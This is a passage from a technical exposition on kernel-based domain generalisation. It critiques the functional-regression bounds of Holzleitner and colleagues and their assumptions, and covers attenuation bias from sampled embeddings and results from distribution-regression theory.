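The matrix S contains the similarities between pairs of source embeddings, S_ij = ∬ m̂_i(u) k(u, v) m̂_j(v) du dv, and the vector s contains the similarities between each source embedding and m̂_T, computed the same way.

The target's predictor is thus a weighted sum of the source predictors. The weights are the same for every x and can be negative. Once λ is fixed, they depend only on unlabelled inputs. The labels affect the predictor through the functions f̂_i.

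Marginal transfer learning also blends one function per source domain, but it uses a single kernel k_X for all of them. Here, each f̂_i is a predictor for its own domain, built with its own kernel. Blending a function from a Gaussian RKHS with one from a periodic kernel's RKHS can give a predictor that lies in neither space. Holzleitner and colleagues therefore regard their algorithm as an extension of marginal transfer.

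Fitting the domains separately also has a drawback, because similar patients no longer share labels as they do in marginal transfer. For a patient with eight labelled cells, the regression function is estimated from those eight alone, so the operator learns from a poor estimate.

### An operator on two points

Suppose inputs can only be 1 or 2 and the output is always the input minus the domain's mean input. The integrals then become sums, an embedding becomes a pair of numbers, and G becomes a 2 × 2 matrix. Let the kernel be 1 for equal inputs and 0.5 for different ones.

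In domain A, three quarters of the inputs are 1 and the rest are 2. Its embedding is therefore 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875 at input 1 and 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625 at input 2. The mean input is 1.25, so the regression function is −0.25 at input 1 and 0.75 at input 2. In domain B, three quarters of the inputs are 2, and in the target domain, half of the inputs are 2.

| Domain | Share of 1s | Embedding at 1 and 2 | Regression function at 1 and 2 |
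|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 0.875 and 0.625 | −0.25 and 0.75 |
| B | 25% | 0.625 and 0.875 | −0.75 and 0.25 |
| Target | 50% | 0.75 and 0.75 | unknown to the learner |

Without noise or a penalty, only one matrix maps both source embeddings to their regression functions:

(G m)(1) = (2/3)·m(1) − (4/3)·m(2)

(G m)(2) = (4/3)·m(1) − (2/3)·m(2).

For domain A, the first line correctly gives 0.583 − 0.833 = −0.25. For the target, the two lines give −0.5 and 0.5, which is correct because the target's mean input is 1.5.

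The small example also shows why the algorithm needs a penalty. The embeddings of A and B differ by only 0.25 at each point, but their regression functions differ by 0.5. The operator has to magnify differences between embeddings, so it also magnifies estimation errors. If the target's estimated embedding is 0.05 too high at input 1 and 0.05 too low at input 2, both predictions are 0.1 too high.

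A penalty limits this magnification but blurs the distinction between domains. Suppose the slope function uses the same kernel and the learned operator is applied to domain A itself. With λ = 0.001, the operator returns 0.97 f_A + 0.03 f_B, which is close to f_A. With λ = 0.1, it returns 0.54 f_A + 0.40 f_B and predicts −0.44 at input 1 instead of −0.25. A strong penalty thus pushes the operator towards nearly the same predictor for every domain, much as a wide bandwidth on embeddings does in marginal transfer learning.

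### What linearity means

The embedding is itself an average, m_P(u) = E[k(u, X′)], where X′ is a random input from the domain. Putting this into the model, with a zero intercept, gives

(G m_P)(x) = E_{X′∼P_X}[ b(x, X′) ], where b(x, x′) = ∫ β(x, u) k(u, x′) du.

The prediction at x is the average of b(x, x′) over all inputs x′ in the domain, where the function b is the same in every domain. In the miniature, b(x, x′) = x − x′, so the prediction is x minus the mean of the domain's inputs.

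Each input contributes to the prediction separately, so the prediction can depend on the mean of X′ or the mean of its square, but not on the variance of X′. Calculating the variance requires subtracting the square of the mean, which involves products of pairs of inputs.

For an equal mixture of two marginals, the operator must also return the average of their two predictions. Marginal transfer learning with a linear kernel on embeddings has the same restriction, which Blanchard and colleagues avoid by using a Gaussian kernel. The functional regression of Holzleitner and colleagues keeps the restriction, although Holzleitner and Pereverzyev (2023) have since analysed a polynomial version for outputs that are single numbers, in *On regularized polynomial functional regression*.

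The earlier example of an unknown offset fits the linear form if the task is to recover the true quantity Z from a device's reading X. The regression function is then x − E[X′], so b(x, x′) = x − x′, as in the miniature. A model with a Gaussian kernel can only approximate this b, but it can do so as closely as one likes on a bounded range. Covariate shift also fits the linear form, with a b that does not depend on x′.

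Label shift does not fit a linear operator. In the earlier example, the inputs have variance 1 in both classes, with mean 0 in the first and mean 2 in the second. If we code the classes as 0 and 1 and let π be the share of the second, the marginal is a mixture of the two input distributions with weights 1 − π and π. An operator that is correct when only one class is present must return 0 everywhere for π = 0 and 1 everywhere for π = 1. Linearity then forces it to predict π at every x for all other shares, which ignores the information x carries about the class.

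The failure is milder when π varies over a limited range. At x = 2, the true probability of the second class is 0.45 when π is 10 per cent and 0.83 when π is 40 per cent. A linear operator that is right in both cases predicts 0.64 when π is 25 per cent, but the correct value is 0.71. An error of this size may be tolerable, but adding source domains will not remove it. This matters for the blood samples, where label shift seemed the more natural description.

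When two groups are merged, their combined regression function gives more weight at each x to the group that produces x more often, as in pooling. A linear operator instead uses the same weights at every x. Under label shift, every domain merges two classes in this way.

Even the offset example fits only if μ never produces merged laboratories. If half of a merged laboratory's readings come from a device with offset 0 and half from one with offset 1, the linear rule subtracts the mean reading and estimates 1.5 from a reading of 2. But a reading of 2 probably comes from the second device, and the true quantity for such a reading averages 1.18.

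### The simulation

Holzleitner and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial data with 100 source domains of 100 points each. The inputs lie between 0 and 1. In each domain, they follow a normal distribution cut off at 0.3 on either side of its mean, and the mean is a random number between 0.3 and 0.7. The outputs are

y = 0.1·sin(3x/mean²) + 0.9 − (1.7(x − 0.5))² + noise.

The parabola is the same in every domain, but the sine wave depends on the domain's mean input. Its wavelength is 0.19 when the mean is 0.3 and 1.03 when the mean is 0.7, so a single bandwidth has to fit very different waves. Choosing a kernel for each domain is meant to handle this variation, and the algorithm used cross-validation to choose between Gaussian and periodic kernels in each one.

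The table gives the mean squared errors, averaged over 20 new domains.

| Predictor | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Fixed parabola | 0.0062 |
| Pooling and marginal transfer | no lower than 0.0042 |
| Functional regression | 0.0029 |
| Regression functions fitted within each domain | 0.0008 |

The last row is a benchmark that uses labels from the domain in question, which domain generalisation methods do not have. Functional regression has about 31 per cent less error than pooling, closing 38 per cent of the gap to this benchmark. Marginal transfer learning did not beat pooling, despite what Holzleitner and his co-authors call an intensive parameter search.

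These figures do not match the stated noise variance of 0.02, because no predictor can have an expected squared error below that when the test outputs contain the noise. Perhaps 0.02 is the standard deviation, which would make the variance 0.0004, or perhaps the errors measure the distance to the noise-free curve. The ranking of the methods is plausible either way, but the relative improvement is harder to interpret. If the errors include noise that no method can predict, functional regression removed slightly more than 31 per cent of the avoidable error.

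The search also covered different kernel options for each method. For pooling, the Gaussian bandwidths were 1, 5 and 10, all at least as wide as the whole input range, while functional regression also had 0.1 and 0.01. Pooling also had narrow periodic kernels, but their period of 1 forces the prediction to be equal at both ends of the range. Marginal transfer learning had a wide choice of bandwidths for k_X, but the only options for its embeddings were a periodic kernel and Gaussian kernels with bandwidths of 0.01 and 0.001. At 0.001, the sampling error in embeddings of 100 points is larger than the distance between even the most different domains, so that option could not have helped. The comparison uses one artificial problem with no reported standard errors, and a broader search might narrow the gap.

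The simulation also tests the method on a case outside its theory. The sine term depends on the marginal only through its mean, so it would be linear in the marginal only if plotting it against the mean gave a straight line, which it does not. At x = 0.5, the term equals 0.005 when the mean is 0.4 and −0.085 when the mean is 0.6. For an equal mixture of two such domains, a linear operator would return the midpoint, −0.040, but the formula gives −0.028 at the mixture's mean of 0.5.

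A linear operator does fairly well here because the simulated domains include no mixtures of this kind. Each marginal is a single hump around its mean, so averaging b(x, x′) over the marginal gives a smoothed copy of b(x, ·) at that mean. The algorithm can offset much of this smoothing by making b(x, ·) wavier than the target curve, and so approximate a curved dependence on the mean. The result is encouraging for the method as an approximation, but it can't confirm the error bound, which assumes a linear model that the data violate.

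The inputs in the simulation are also one-dimensional, which makes the computation easier. The algorithm has to integrate over the input space, and the implementation does so on a grid of 1,000 equally spaced points. At the same spacing, two attributes would need a million points and three would need a billion. Even with ten points per attribute, ten attributes would need ten billion. Holzleitner and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty.

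The estimator does not need the grid, however. In the closed form above, integrals appear only in the similarities S and s. If the kernels are Gaussian and the input space is a rectangular box, each integral splits into averages of products with one factor per attribute, so its computation time grows in proportion to the number of attributes. An implementation that uses this could handle inputs like the measurements of blood cells, but it would still have to estimate a slope function with twice as many variables as there are attributes, from only N pairs of functions.

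## What does the functional-regression bound say, and can its assumptions hold?

Functional regression offers what marginal transfer learning lacked, an excess-risk rate. Holzleitner and colleagues state it as Theorem 6 of their 2023 preprint. Under ten assumptions, and with suitable penalties, the learned rule f̂ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Excess(f̂) ≤ C′(n) · (log(4/δ)/δ²) · N^(−1/(1+c₆)).

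The exponent c₆ lies between 0 and 1, so the bound falls almost like 1/N at best and like 1/√N at worst. The sample size n enters only through

C′(n) = A·(a₁·n^(−1/(1+c₃)) + a₂/n + σ²) + B,

where A, B, a₁ and a₂ are constants and c₃ is another exponent between 0 and 1. Inside the brackets, the term with a₁ comes from the ridge regression in each domain and the term with a₂ from the estimated embeddings. The last term, σ², is the variance of ε, the part of the regression function that the marginal does not determine.

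As n grows, C′(n) falls only to Aσ² + B, so more data per domain cannot make up for a lack of domains. This is plausible, because each domain is a single training example for the operator. More surprisingly, the bound still goes to zero as N grows with n fixed at 4, whereas the two-term bound of Blanchard and colleagues has a term in n that remains however many domains are added. Both bounds concern the idealised risk, so the difference must come from their assumptions.

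### Effective dimension and the exponent

To learn the operator G, the algorithm needs source embeddings that extend in many directions. They usually extend a long way in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest. Let t₁ ≥ t₂ ≥ … measure the average squared size of the estimated embeddings in each direction, weighted by how easily the kernel can represent a slope in that direction. Formally, the t_j are the eigenvalues of an operator that combines the kernel with the covariance of the embeddings. The effective dimension at penalty strength λ is

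d(λ) = Σ_j t_j/(t_j + λ).

A direction with t_j far above λ adds almost 1 to the sum, and one with t_j far below λ adds almost nothing. If t_j = 1/j², for example, the effective dimension grows like λ^(−1/2) as λ shrinks, from 15 at λ = 0.01 to 157 at λ = 0.0001.

One assumption is that d(λ) ≤ c₅·λ^(−c₆), so the exponent c₆ limits how fast d(λ) can grow as λ shrinks. Eigenvalues that fall like 1/j^p give c₆ = 1/p. With a Gaussian kernel on a bounded interval, the eigenvalues fall faster than any power of 1/j, so c₆ can be arbitrarily close to 0, although c₅ may grow as c₆ shrinks.

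### From sampling noise to a rate

The excess risk equals the average, over new domains, of the squared distance between Ĝm_P and Gm_P, where Ĝ is the learned operator. (One line of the preprint's derivation takes the lowest possible risk to be that of f_P itself, which is right only if ε is zero. The distance it arrives at is correct anyway, because ε has mean zero and is independent of the marginal.)

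The learner sees neither the embedding m_i of source domain i nor its regression function f_i, only the estimates m̂_i and f̂_i. The proof therefore rewrites the model in terms of the estimates:

f̂_i = G m̂_i + (f̂_i − f_i) − G(m̂_i − m_i) + ε_i.

It treats the last three terms as a single noise term, whose variance σ̄² is the expression in brackets in C′(n). Assumptions B3 and B4 are there to make this noise independent of m̂_i and zero on average. The problem is then functional regression with N exactly known inputs m̂_i and noisy outputs, so the proof can follow the analysis of Tong and colleagues.

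The learned operator differs from G for two reasons. Averaging over N domains leaves noise of squared size about σ̄²·d(λ)/N, since the noise affects the estimate in only about d(λ) directions. The penalty also shrinks the slope function β towards zero, which adds about λ‖β‖². Both expressions use averages over μ, while the algorithm uses averages over the N domains. A concentration inequality by Pinelis for random vectors in a Hilbert space shows that, with high probability, this difference increases the error by at most a constant factor as long as d(λ)/(λN) stays bounded.

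A larger λ reduces the error from noise but increases the error from the penalty. Setting λ^(−c₆)/N equal to λ balances the two and gives λ = N^(−1/(1+c₆)), which is the rate in the theorem. With 1,000 domains and t_j = 1/j², λ is 0.01, the noise contributes about 0.015σ̄² and the penalty contributes about 0.01‖β‖².

Corollary 7 of the preprint states the result of this argument. For a new domain known through n inputs with estimated embedding m̂,

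E‖(Ĝ − G)m̂‖² ≤ C · (log(4/δ)/δ²) · N^(−1/(1+c₆)),

where the norm integrates the squared difference over the whole input space and C depends on σ̄². Lemma 5 uses assumption B2 to convert this into a bound on the distance between the operators Ĝ and G themselves. Theorem 6 then follows from the fact that embeddings have bounded size.

### The price of confidence

At δ = 0.05, the factor log(4/δ)/δ² is 4.38/0.0025, or about 1,750. Ignoring constants, N must exceed 1,750 at the fastest rate and 3 million at the slowest for the bound to fall below 1. At δ = 0.01, the factor is about 60,000. The gap bounds for marginal transfer learning depend on δ only through √log(1/δ).

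The final constant contains the logarithm only to the first power, which also seems to be a slip. Before squaring, step (38) of the preprint bounds the noise contribution by an expression with log(4/δ)² in the numerator and δ in the denominator, so squaring should give log(4/δ)⁴/δ². All the other factors, including δ, are squared in the final constant. With the fourth power of the logarithm, the factor is about 147,000 at δ = 0.05.

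In another step of the proof, the preprint cites Chebyshev's inequality to control the noise but states the weaker bound that follows from Markov's inequality. For the squared error, Chebyshev's inequality gives 2/δ where the preprint has 4/δ². Using 2/δ reduces the corrected factor from 147,000 to about 3,700, which is not much worse than the published figure.

The table gives the N at which the product of this factor and the rate falls below 1, for δ = 0.05.

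| c₆ | Rate | As stated | Fourth power of the logarithm | Fourth power and Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1/N | 1,750 | 147,000 | 3,700 |
| 0.5 | N^(−2/3) | 73,000 | 57 million | 220,000 |
| 1 | 1/√N | 3.1 million | 22 billion | 14 million |

The constants make the bound much looser. The constant multiplying the ridge regression's error, which the preprint writes out in full, is about 9 trillion even if the kernel, the outputs and the other constants all have size 1. Nobody could use the bound to decide how many patients an archive needs, so it is of interest for its exponents.

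### The ten assumptions

Holzleitner and colleagues take assumptions A1 to A6 from earlier work on regression and add B1 to B4 for domain generalisation.

| Assumption | In plain words | Can it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | The kernels are continuous and share one bound, on a compact input space | Yes, for instruments with a fixed range |
| A2 | Every regression function has a bounded norm in the RKHS of one of the kernels | For smooth functions, but not for jumps |
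| A3 | The effective dimension within each domain grows at most like λ^(−c₃) | Always, with c₃ = 1 |
| A4 | The slope function has a bounded norm in the RKHS of a universal kernel | Depends on μ |
| A5 | The effective dimension of the embeddings grows at most like λ^(−c₆) | Always, with c₆ = 1 |
| A6 | The operator has no intercept | Restrictive, but easy to repair |
| B1 | Every domain's input density lies between two fixed positive numbers | Only if every domain covers the whole input space |
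| B2 | The embeddings extend by at least a fixed amount in every direction | Not for continuous inputs |
| B3 | The estimation errors are independent of the estimated embedding | Only if the marginal is useless |
| B4 | The estimation errors are zero on average | For embeddings, but not in general for ridge regression |

The preprint describes B1 to B4 as groundwork for new algorithms and analyses rather than a complete theory, and it suggests ways to relax B3 and B4. It does not raise the objections below, which apply to the assumptions as the preprint states them. The abstract of the journal version, accepted in February 2024, still claims finite-sample bounds for the idealised risk. In that version, Holzleitner and colleagues cite all the works on which the preprint's proof relies. They also added two references, on regularisation in domain adaptation and on mathematical functions, so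 the text changed somewhere, and the theorem or its assumptions may be worded differently.

Most of the A assumptions are mild. A3 and A5 hold automatically with exponent 1, because d(λ) is at most the sum of the eigenvalues divided by λ, and this sum is finite for a bounded kernel on a compact set. Smaller exponents only make convergence faster. But A2 excludes problems such as the rotated ellipses, because the mean output there jumps from 1 to −1 at the major axis and every function in a Gaussian RKHS is continuous.

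With a Gaussian kernel and no intercept, A4 and A6 together exclude covariate shift, the easiest case, from the theorem. Under covariate shift the operator should return the same function f for every domain. In the linear model, the prediction at x is the average of b(x, x′) over the domain's inputs x′, so b(x, x′) must equal f(x), which is constant in x′. But on an interval, the RKHS of a Gaussian kernel contains no constant function except zero. Adding a constant to the kernel would fix this.

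### Domains that cover different inputs

B1 requires that, for every domain, a function's average square over the domain's inputs and its average square over the whole input space stay within a fixed multiple of each other. This is the same as requiring each domain's input density, relative to the uniform distribution, to stay between two positive numbers.

B1 fails when the domains are photographs and pencil sketches, or two hospitals, one of which never admits children. It also fails in the simulation Holzleitner and colleagues use to test their algorithm, where a domain with mean 0.3 has no inputs above 0.6.

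Even where B1 holds, its constant can be enormous. For example, a normal distribution with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1, truncated to [0, 1], has positive density throughout that interval. But its density at x = 1 is only about 9 × 10⁻¹¹, so the bound multiplies the ridge regression error by at least 11 billion.

B1 also points to a weakness in the algorithm. When the algorithm learns the operator, it treats each fitted function f̂_i as an observation over the whole input space. Where domain i has no inputs, f̂_i is an extrapolation, which returns to zero if the Gaussian kernel is narrow. At x = 0.9 in the simulation, about three quarters of the source domains have no inputs, yet their fitted values there count as much as those of the other domains. Weighting each domain's errors according to where that domain has inputs might help, but the regressions at different values of x would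 no longer share one set of weights.

### A lower bound that cannot exist

B2 concerns the covariance of the estimated embeddings, C(s, t) = E[m̂(s)m̂(t)]. It asks for a constant c₇ such that, for every function g of two inputs,

‖g‖² ≤ c₇ · ⟨G_C g, g⟩,

where G_C applies the covariance to the second argument of g. If g is the error in the learned slope function, the right-hand side is c₇ times its average effect on predictions. B2 thus asserts that no error in the slope can hide from the data.

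B2 cannot hold for continuous inputs. For example, with inputs between 0 and 1 and a Gaussian kernel, embeddings have norm at most 1. The eigenvalues of the covariance therefore sum to at most 1, so the j-th largest is at most 1/j. If g depends only on its second argument and equals the j-th eigenfunction, the left-hand side of B2 is 1 and the right-hand side is at most c₇/j. B2 then requires c₇ ≥ j for every j, which is impossible for any finite c₇.

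The same argument works whenever the kernel is continuous, the input space is compact and the functions on it form an infinite-dimensional space. The covariance operator is then compact, so its eigenvalues tend to zero. G_C also has eigenvalues arbitrarily close to zero, even though it acts on functions of two arguments and is generally not compact. Mollenhauer, Mücke and Sullivan (2022) prove in *Learning linear operators* that such an operator has the same spectrum as the covariance operator it comes from, with each eigenvalue occurring infinitely often. Restricting B2 to slope functions in the RKHS doesn't help, because for a universal kernel these functions can approximate any other slope function arbitrarily well.

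B2 can hold if there are finitely many possible inputs. In the earlier example with two inputs, if domains A and B are equally likely and the samples are very large, the eigenvalues are 1.125 and 0.031, and B2 holds with c₇ = 32. But with measurements on a continuous scale, no meta-distribution satisfies all ten assumptions, so Theorem 6 as stated never applies.

### Why the proof does not need it

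Prediction does not require recovering the slope function in every direction. A slope error of size 1 in a direction where the embeddings have an average squared size of 0.0001 adds only 0.0001 to the squared prediction error. Work on functional regression has long used this fact. Lian derives rates for the prediction risk without assuming that the kernel and the covariance favour the same directions. *Optimal rate for prediction when predictor and response are functions* (2020) establishes the best possible rates for a model in which a slope function need not exist.

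Corollary 7 is a statement about prediction, and its proof does not use B2. It concerns estimated embeddings, while the idealised risk uses exact ones, but one more line connects them. For any domain P, the expectation of m̂ is m_P, and Ĝ − G is linear. Jensen's inequality then gives

‖(Ĝ − G)m_P‖² ≤ E[ ‖(Ĝ − G)m̂‖² | P ].

Averaging over P shows that the error with exact embeddings is at most the error that Corollary 7 bounds. The upper half of B1 turns this into a bound on the excess risk. The rate in Theorem 6 therefore follows from the other nine assumptions, with a smaller constant, and the preprint did not need to go through Lemma 5.

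Recovering the operator is harder. Mollenhauer and colleagues show that the best linear operator, if one exists, is unique exactly when the covariance maps only the zero function to zero. Continuous inputs can meet this condition, but the covariance's eigenvalues can still approach zero, so two very different operators may make nearly the same predictions.

### Errors that are part of the input

Without B2, the bound depends on whether the estimation errors behave like independent noise, as B3 and B4 require. Under B4, the errors must average to zero over domains and samples. The embedding errors always meet this condition, because the expectation of m̂ is m_P and G is linear.

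Ridge regression is different because its penalty pulls every estimate towards zero. Suppose the output is 1 for every input in every domain, and the kernel is so wide that it is close to 1 for every pair of inputs. The fitted value is then about 1/(1 + λ_i), where λ_i is the penalty within domain i. With n = 100 and c₃ = 1, the theorem sets λ_i to 0.1, so the estimate in each domain is about 0.91. Averaging over a million domains still gives about 0.91. The ridge error would average to zero if every domain were paired with one that differed only in having outputs of the opposite sign. But the error would still depend on f_P, and so in general on the marginal, which violates B3.

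The error in the embedding causes a more basic problem. Write e = m̂ − m_P, so that m̂ = m_P + e. B3 requires Ge to be independent of m̂, although e is one of the two parts of m̂. Since e has mean zero within each domain,

E⟨Ge, Gm̂⟩ = E⟨Ge, Gm_P⟩ + E‖Ge‖² = E‖Ge‖².

If Ge were independent of m̂, the left-hand side would be zero because Ge has mean zero. B3 can therefore hold only if Ge is always zero, which means sampling error in the embedding never affects the prediction.

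The value of Ge at x is the sample average of b(x, X′) minus its expectation, so its variance is the variance of b(x, X′) divided by n. This variance is zero only if b(x, x′) is constant in x′ over the inputs of each domain. Under B1, every domain covers the whole input space, so the constant is the same for all of them and G returns the same function whatever the marginal. B1 and B3 can therefore both hold only when the marginal is useless and pooling has the same optimum. With a Gaussian kernel, the only such operator predicts zero everywhere.

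The relaxations that Holzleitner and colleagues mention do not remove this difficulty. For B3, they point to techniques by Jin, Lu and colleagues that do not require independent noise. The linear model of Mollenhauer and colleagues, for instance, requires only that the noise have mean zero at each value of the input. Here the input is m̂, and if Ge had mean zero at each value of m̂, Ge would again have to be zero, by the calculation above. The ridge error could in principle cancel the correlation, but there is no reason to expect this. For B4, the preprint suggests that the errors need only have mean zero within each domain, but the correlation is present even though the embedding error already satisfies this condition.

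### A regression with a noisy input

Scalar regression shows what this correlation does. Suppose y = βu, where u has mean 0 and variance 1, but we observe w = u + e, where e is independent noise with variance 0.25. The slope of the regression of y on w is

Cov(y, w)/Var(w) = β/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8β.

More data make the estimate more precise, but it still approaches 0.8β instead of β. Statisticians call this attenuation bias. According to *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025), the estimated slope shrinks by about 10 per cent when the noise is a third as large as the signal and by half when they are equally large. Errors in y average out, so the bias comes only from errors in the input and persists even with perfect labels.

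The earlier example of an unknown offset becomes this regression if each laboratory supplies four readings. The task is again to recover the true quantity from a reading x, so the regression function is x − b, where b is the laboratory's offset. The mean of the four readings equals b, which has variance 1, plus an error of variance 0.25. Even if the ridge regressions recovered x − b perfectly in every source laboratory, a regression on the mean readings would learn to subtract only 0.8 times the mean.

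Under the idealised risk, this rule receives the exact marginal of a new laboratory. It predicts x − 0.8b, but the right answer is x − b, so its mean squared error is 0.2² = 0.04 for any number of source laboratories.

Patel, Manickam and colleagues (2022), in *Error-in-variables modelling for operator learning*, prove the corresponding result for linear operators between functions on a finite grid. If the inputs contain independent noise of variance s² at each point, the operator that minimises the expected squared loss is

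E[v uᵀ]·(E[u uᵀ] + s²I)⁻¹,

where u is the noiseless input and v the noiseless output. The noise inflates the matrix that the formula inverts, which shrinks the result even with infinitely many training pairs.

For embeddings, the noise is neither independent between points nor equally large everywhere. But if the ridge regressions were perfect, the same calculation would give, as N grows, n stays fixed and λ goes to zero, the limit

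Ĝ → G·S·(S + Q/n)⁻¹.

Here S is the covariance of the exact embeddings across domains, and Q is the average covariance of k(·, X) within a domain. In a direction where the exact embeddings have average squared size s and the sampling error has variance q/n, the error multiplies the slope by s/(s + q/n).

The damage can therefore be small or large. With 100 readings per laboratory, the offset rule subtracts 0.99 times the mean, and its excess risk is only 0.0001. But in directions where the exact embeddings are no larger than their sampling error, the slope still shrinks by half or more. If the correct predictor depends on such fine details of the marginal, 100 inputs per domain may be far too few.

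Patel and colleagues found a strong bias when they trained a model on noisy functions to learn the operator in Burgers' equation, a simple nonlinear equation of fluid flow. On 1,000 test functions, the model's outputs had an average norm of 2.40, compared with 7.75 for the true operator. Standard remedies for overfitting did not remove the bias. For a different equation, their corrected and uncorrected methods did about equally well, and they suggest that the size of the bias depends on how smooth the operator is.

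### Why the bound vanishes at fixed n

In the offset example with n = 4, the excess risk stays at 0.04 as N grows, but the bound in Theorem 6 goes to zero. The proof treats the embedding error as noise in the regression's output, which B3 and B4 allow to average out over domains. But the error is in the input, so it changes the value to which the slope converges. No choice of constants can fix this, because every term in the bound goes to zero as N grows with n fixed.

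With a different algorithm, the excess risk could go to zero at n = 4 in this example. The algorithm would use the spread of readings within each laboratory to estimate the sampling variance of the mean of four, which is about 0.25. It would then work out the factor 0.8 from this variance and divide the learned slope by it. Patel and colleagues correct for noise differently, by filtering rough noise out of smooth functions. This would not work for embeddings, because the error m̂ − m_P is an average of kernel functions and is just as smooth as the embedding.

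### When the shrunken slope is best

Whether to correct the slope depends on how much we know about the target. If a new laboratory also supplies only n_T readings, a rule that subtracts a times their mean has mean squared error (1 − a)² + a²/n_T.

| Readings from the target | Error with a = 0.8 | Error with a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| 9 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.010 |
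| Exact marginal | 0.040 | 0 |

With four readings, the shrunken slope works best because a large sample mean is due partly to a large offset and partly to chance, and subtracting only 80 per cent of the mean allows for this. With ten or more readings, the full slope does better. The regression learned the slope that suits samples of the size it trained on. Marginal transfer learning does much the same in Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for samples of the same kind.

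This suggests a more defensible version of Corollary 7. Let G_n be the linear operator that best predicts the fitted function f̂ from m̂, an embedding of n inputs. If we replace G with G_n, the remaining error f̂ − G_n m̂ is uncorrelated with m̂, because otherwise a different linear operator would predict better. The proof uses B3 and B4 mainly to ensure this lack of correlation. If the errors are also bounded and G_n has a slope function that satisfies A4, the rest of the proof should hold and give the same rate in N.

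Such a result would show that the algorithm approaches the best linear rule for targets with n inputs. That rule could still be poor at small n, because G_n predicts the ridge estimates, which fall short of f_P. The result also would not bound the idealised risk, because that requires n to grow with N.

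## Which results on regression from sampled distributions could replace those assumptions?

The functional-regression bound fails at fixed n because its proof treats the error in an estimated embedding as noise in the output. The theory of distribution regression handles the same error without assuming independence. In distribution regression, each observation pairs a label with a distribution, which the learner sees only through a sample. Szabó, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Theory for Distribution Regression*, give the example of a patient whose blood tests form the sample and whose health indicator is the label.

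In domain generalisation, the regression function f_P replaces the health indicator, and the learner must estimate it. A theorem without assumptions B2, B3 and B4 must therefore handle both sampled inputs and estimated, function-valued outputs.

### A bound that keeps the sampling error

Suppose the learner has N distributions with labels y_1, …, y_N and n points from each distribution. Szabó and colleagues compute the embeddings m̂_i and fit a function F̂ by kernel ridge regression, minimising

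(1/N) Σ_i (F(m̂_i) − y_i)² + λ‖F‖².

F belongs to the RKHS of a kernel K on embeddings. K can be Gaussian as well as linear, so F need not be linear in the marginal. The results concern the expected squared error of F̂ on a new distribution when F̂ receives that distribution's exact embedding, as in the idealised risk.

Let F_exact be the function that ridge regression would produce from the exact embeddings and the same labels. Caponnetto and De Vito had already bounded the error of F_exact, so only its distance from F̂ remained to be bounded. With high probability, all N estimated embeddings lie within a constant times √(log N/n) of the exact ones. If K satisfies the smoothness condition of Blanchard and colleagues with α = 1, each function K(·, m̂_i) is about equally close to K(·, m_i). Ridge regression can magnify these errors in the predictions by at most a factor of order 1/√λ. The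 squared distance between the predictions of F̂ and F_exact is therefore at most of order log N/(nλ). The argument uses only the size of the errors, so the errors may depend on m̂_i and need not average to zero.

Up to constants, the main terms of the excess-risk bound are

λ^c + 1/(N·λ^(1/p)) + log N/(nλ).

The penalty causes an error of λ^c, where c lies between 1 and 2 and is larger for a smoother target function. The term with 1/N reflects the limited number of distributions. Its exponent depends on how fast the eigenvalues that define the effective dimension decay, which is like 1/j^p with p > 1. Setting λ = N^(−p/(pc+1)) balances these two terms and gives the rate N^(−pc/(pc+1)). No method can guarantee a faster rate for this class of problems, even when the distributions are known exactly. Sampling does not slow the rate if n is at least of order N^(p(c+1)/(pc+1))·log N. For p = 2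 and c = 1.5, the rate is N^(−3/4), and n of order N^(5/4)·log N is enough.

As c approaches 1, the rate approaches N^(−p/(p+1)), which is the rate in Theorem 6 of Holzleitner and colleagues when c₆ = 1/p. With exact labels, the same rate is therefore available without B3 and B4, but n has to grow with N. If n stays at 4 while λ shrinks, the term log N/(nλ) grows and the bound does not go to zero, which agrees with the offset example.

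Requiring higher confidence also weakens this guarantee less than it weakens Theorem 6. The failure probability δ enters mainly through log²(6/δ), which is 23 at δ = 0.05 and 41 at δ = 0.01, while the corresponding factors in Theorem 6 are about 1,750 and 60,000. But the constants are no more practical than in Theorem 6. With p = 2, c = 1.5, λ = N^(−1/2) and kernel constants of 1, the theorem's condition on N requires at least a trillion distributions.

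These rates assume that the best function lies in the RKHS. Szabó and colleagues also treat the case where it does not, describing its smoothness by a number s between 0 and 1. The excess risk falls like N^(−2s/(s+2)) if n is of order N^(2(s+1)/(s+2))·log N. For s = 1, the rate is N^(−2/3) and n is about N^(4/3). Without any smoothness condition, they still prove convergence to the lowest risk that functions in the RKHS can approach.

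### Sampling errors that partly cancel

The argument above adds up the sizes of the N embedding errors, as if they all moved the estimate in the same direction. Bachoc, Béthune and colleagues (2023), in *Improved learning theory for kernel distribution regression with two-stage sampling*, show that these errors partly cancel when the embedding is near-unbiased, meaning that its error is the sum of a part with mean zero and size 1/√n and a remainder of size 1/n. The kernel mean embedding meets this condition with no remainder, because m̂ has expectation m_P. They show that two embeddings based on optimal transport, which compares distributions by how much mass must move, and how far, to turn one into the other, also meet it, one of them under extra smoothness conditions.

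Earlier proofs bounded the RKHS-norm distance between F̂ and F_exact by a term of order 1/(λ√n). The bound of Bachoc and colleagues has four terms, including 1/(λn) and 1/(λ√(Nn)). Ignoring λ, with N = 1,000 and n = 100, 1/√n is 0.1, while 1/n is 0.01 and 1/√(Nn) is about 0.003.

The term with √(Nn) comes from averaging N independent errors with mean zero. The term with 1/n remains however many distributions there are, as does attenuation bias. In the offset example, the learned slope falls short of 1 by 1/(n + 1) for any number of laboratories, because the slope depends on the squares of the errors, which cannot cancel.

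Partial cancellation greatly reduces the sample size needed from each distribution. For p = 2 and c = 1.5, the required n falls from order N^(5/4) to order N^(7/8). With 1,000 distributions, that is from about 5,600 points to about 420, ignoring constants. In one experiment, Bachoc and colleagues predicted how groups of people voted from 979 distributions with an average of 2,500 points each. If p and c had these values there, 2,500 points would satisfy the new requirement but not the old one. When p(1 − c/2) exceeds 3/4, however, n must still grow faster than N.

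Bachoc and colleagues consider only labels that are single numbers, so their theorem does not cover regression functions.

### Outputs that are functions

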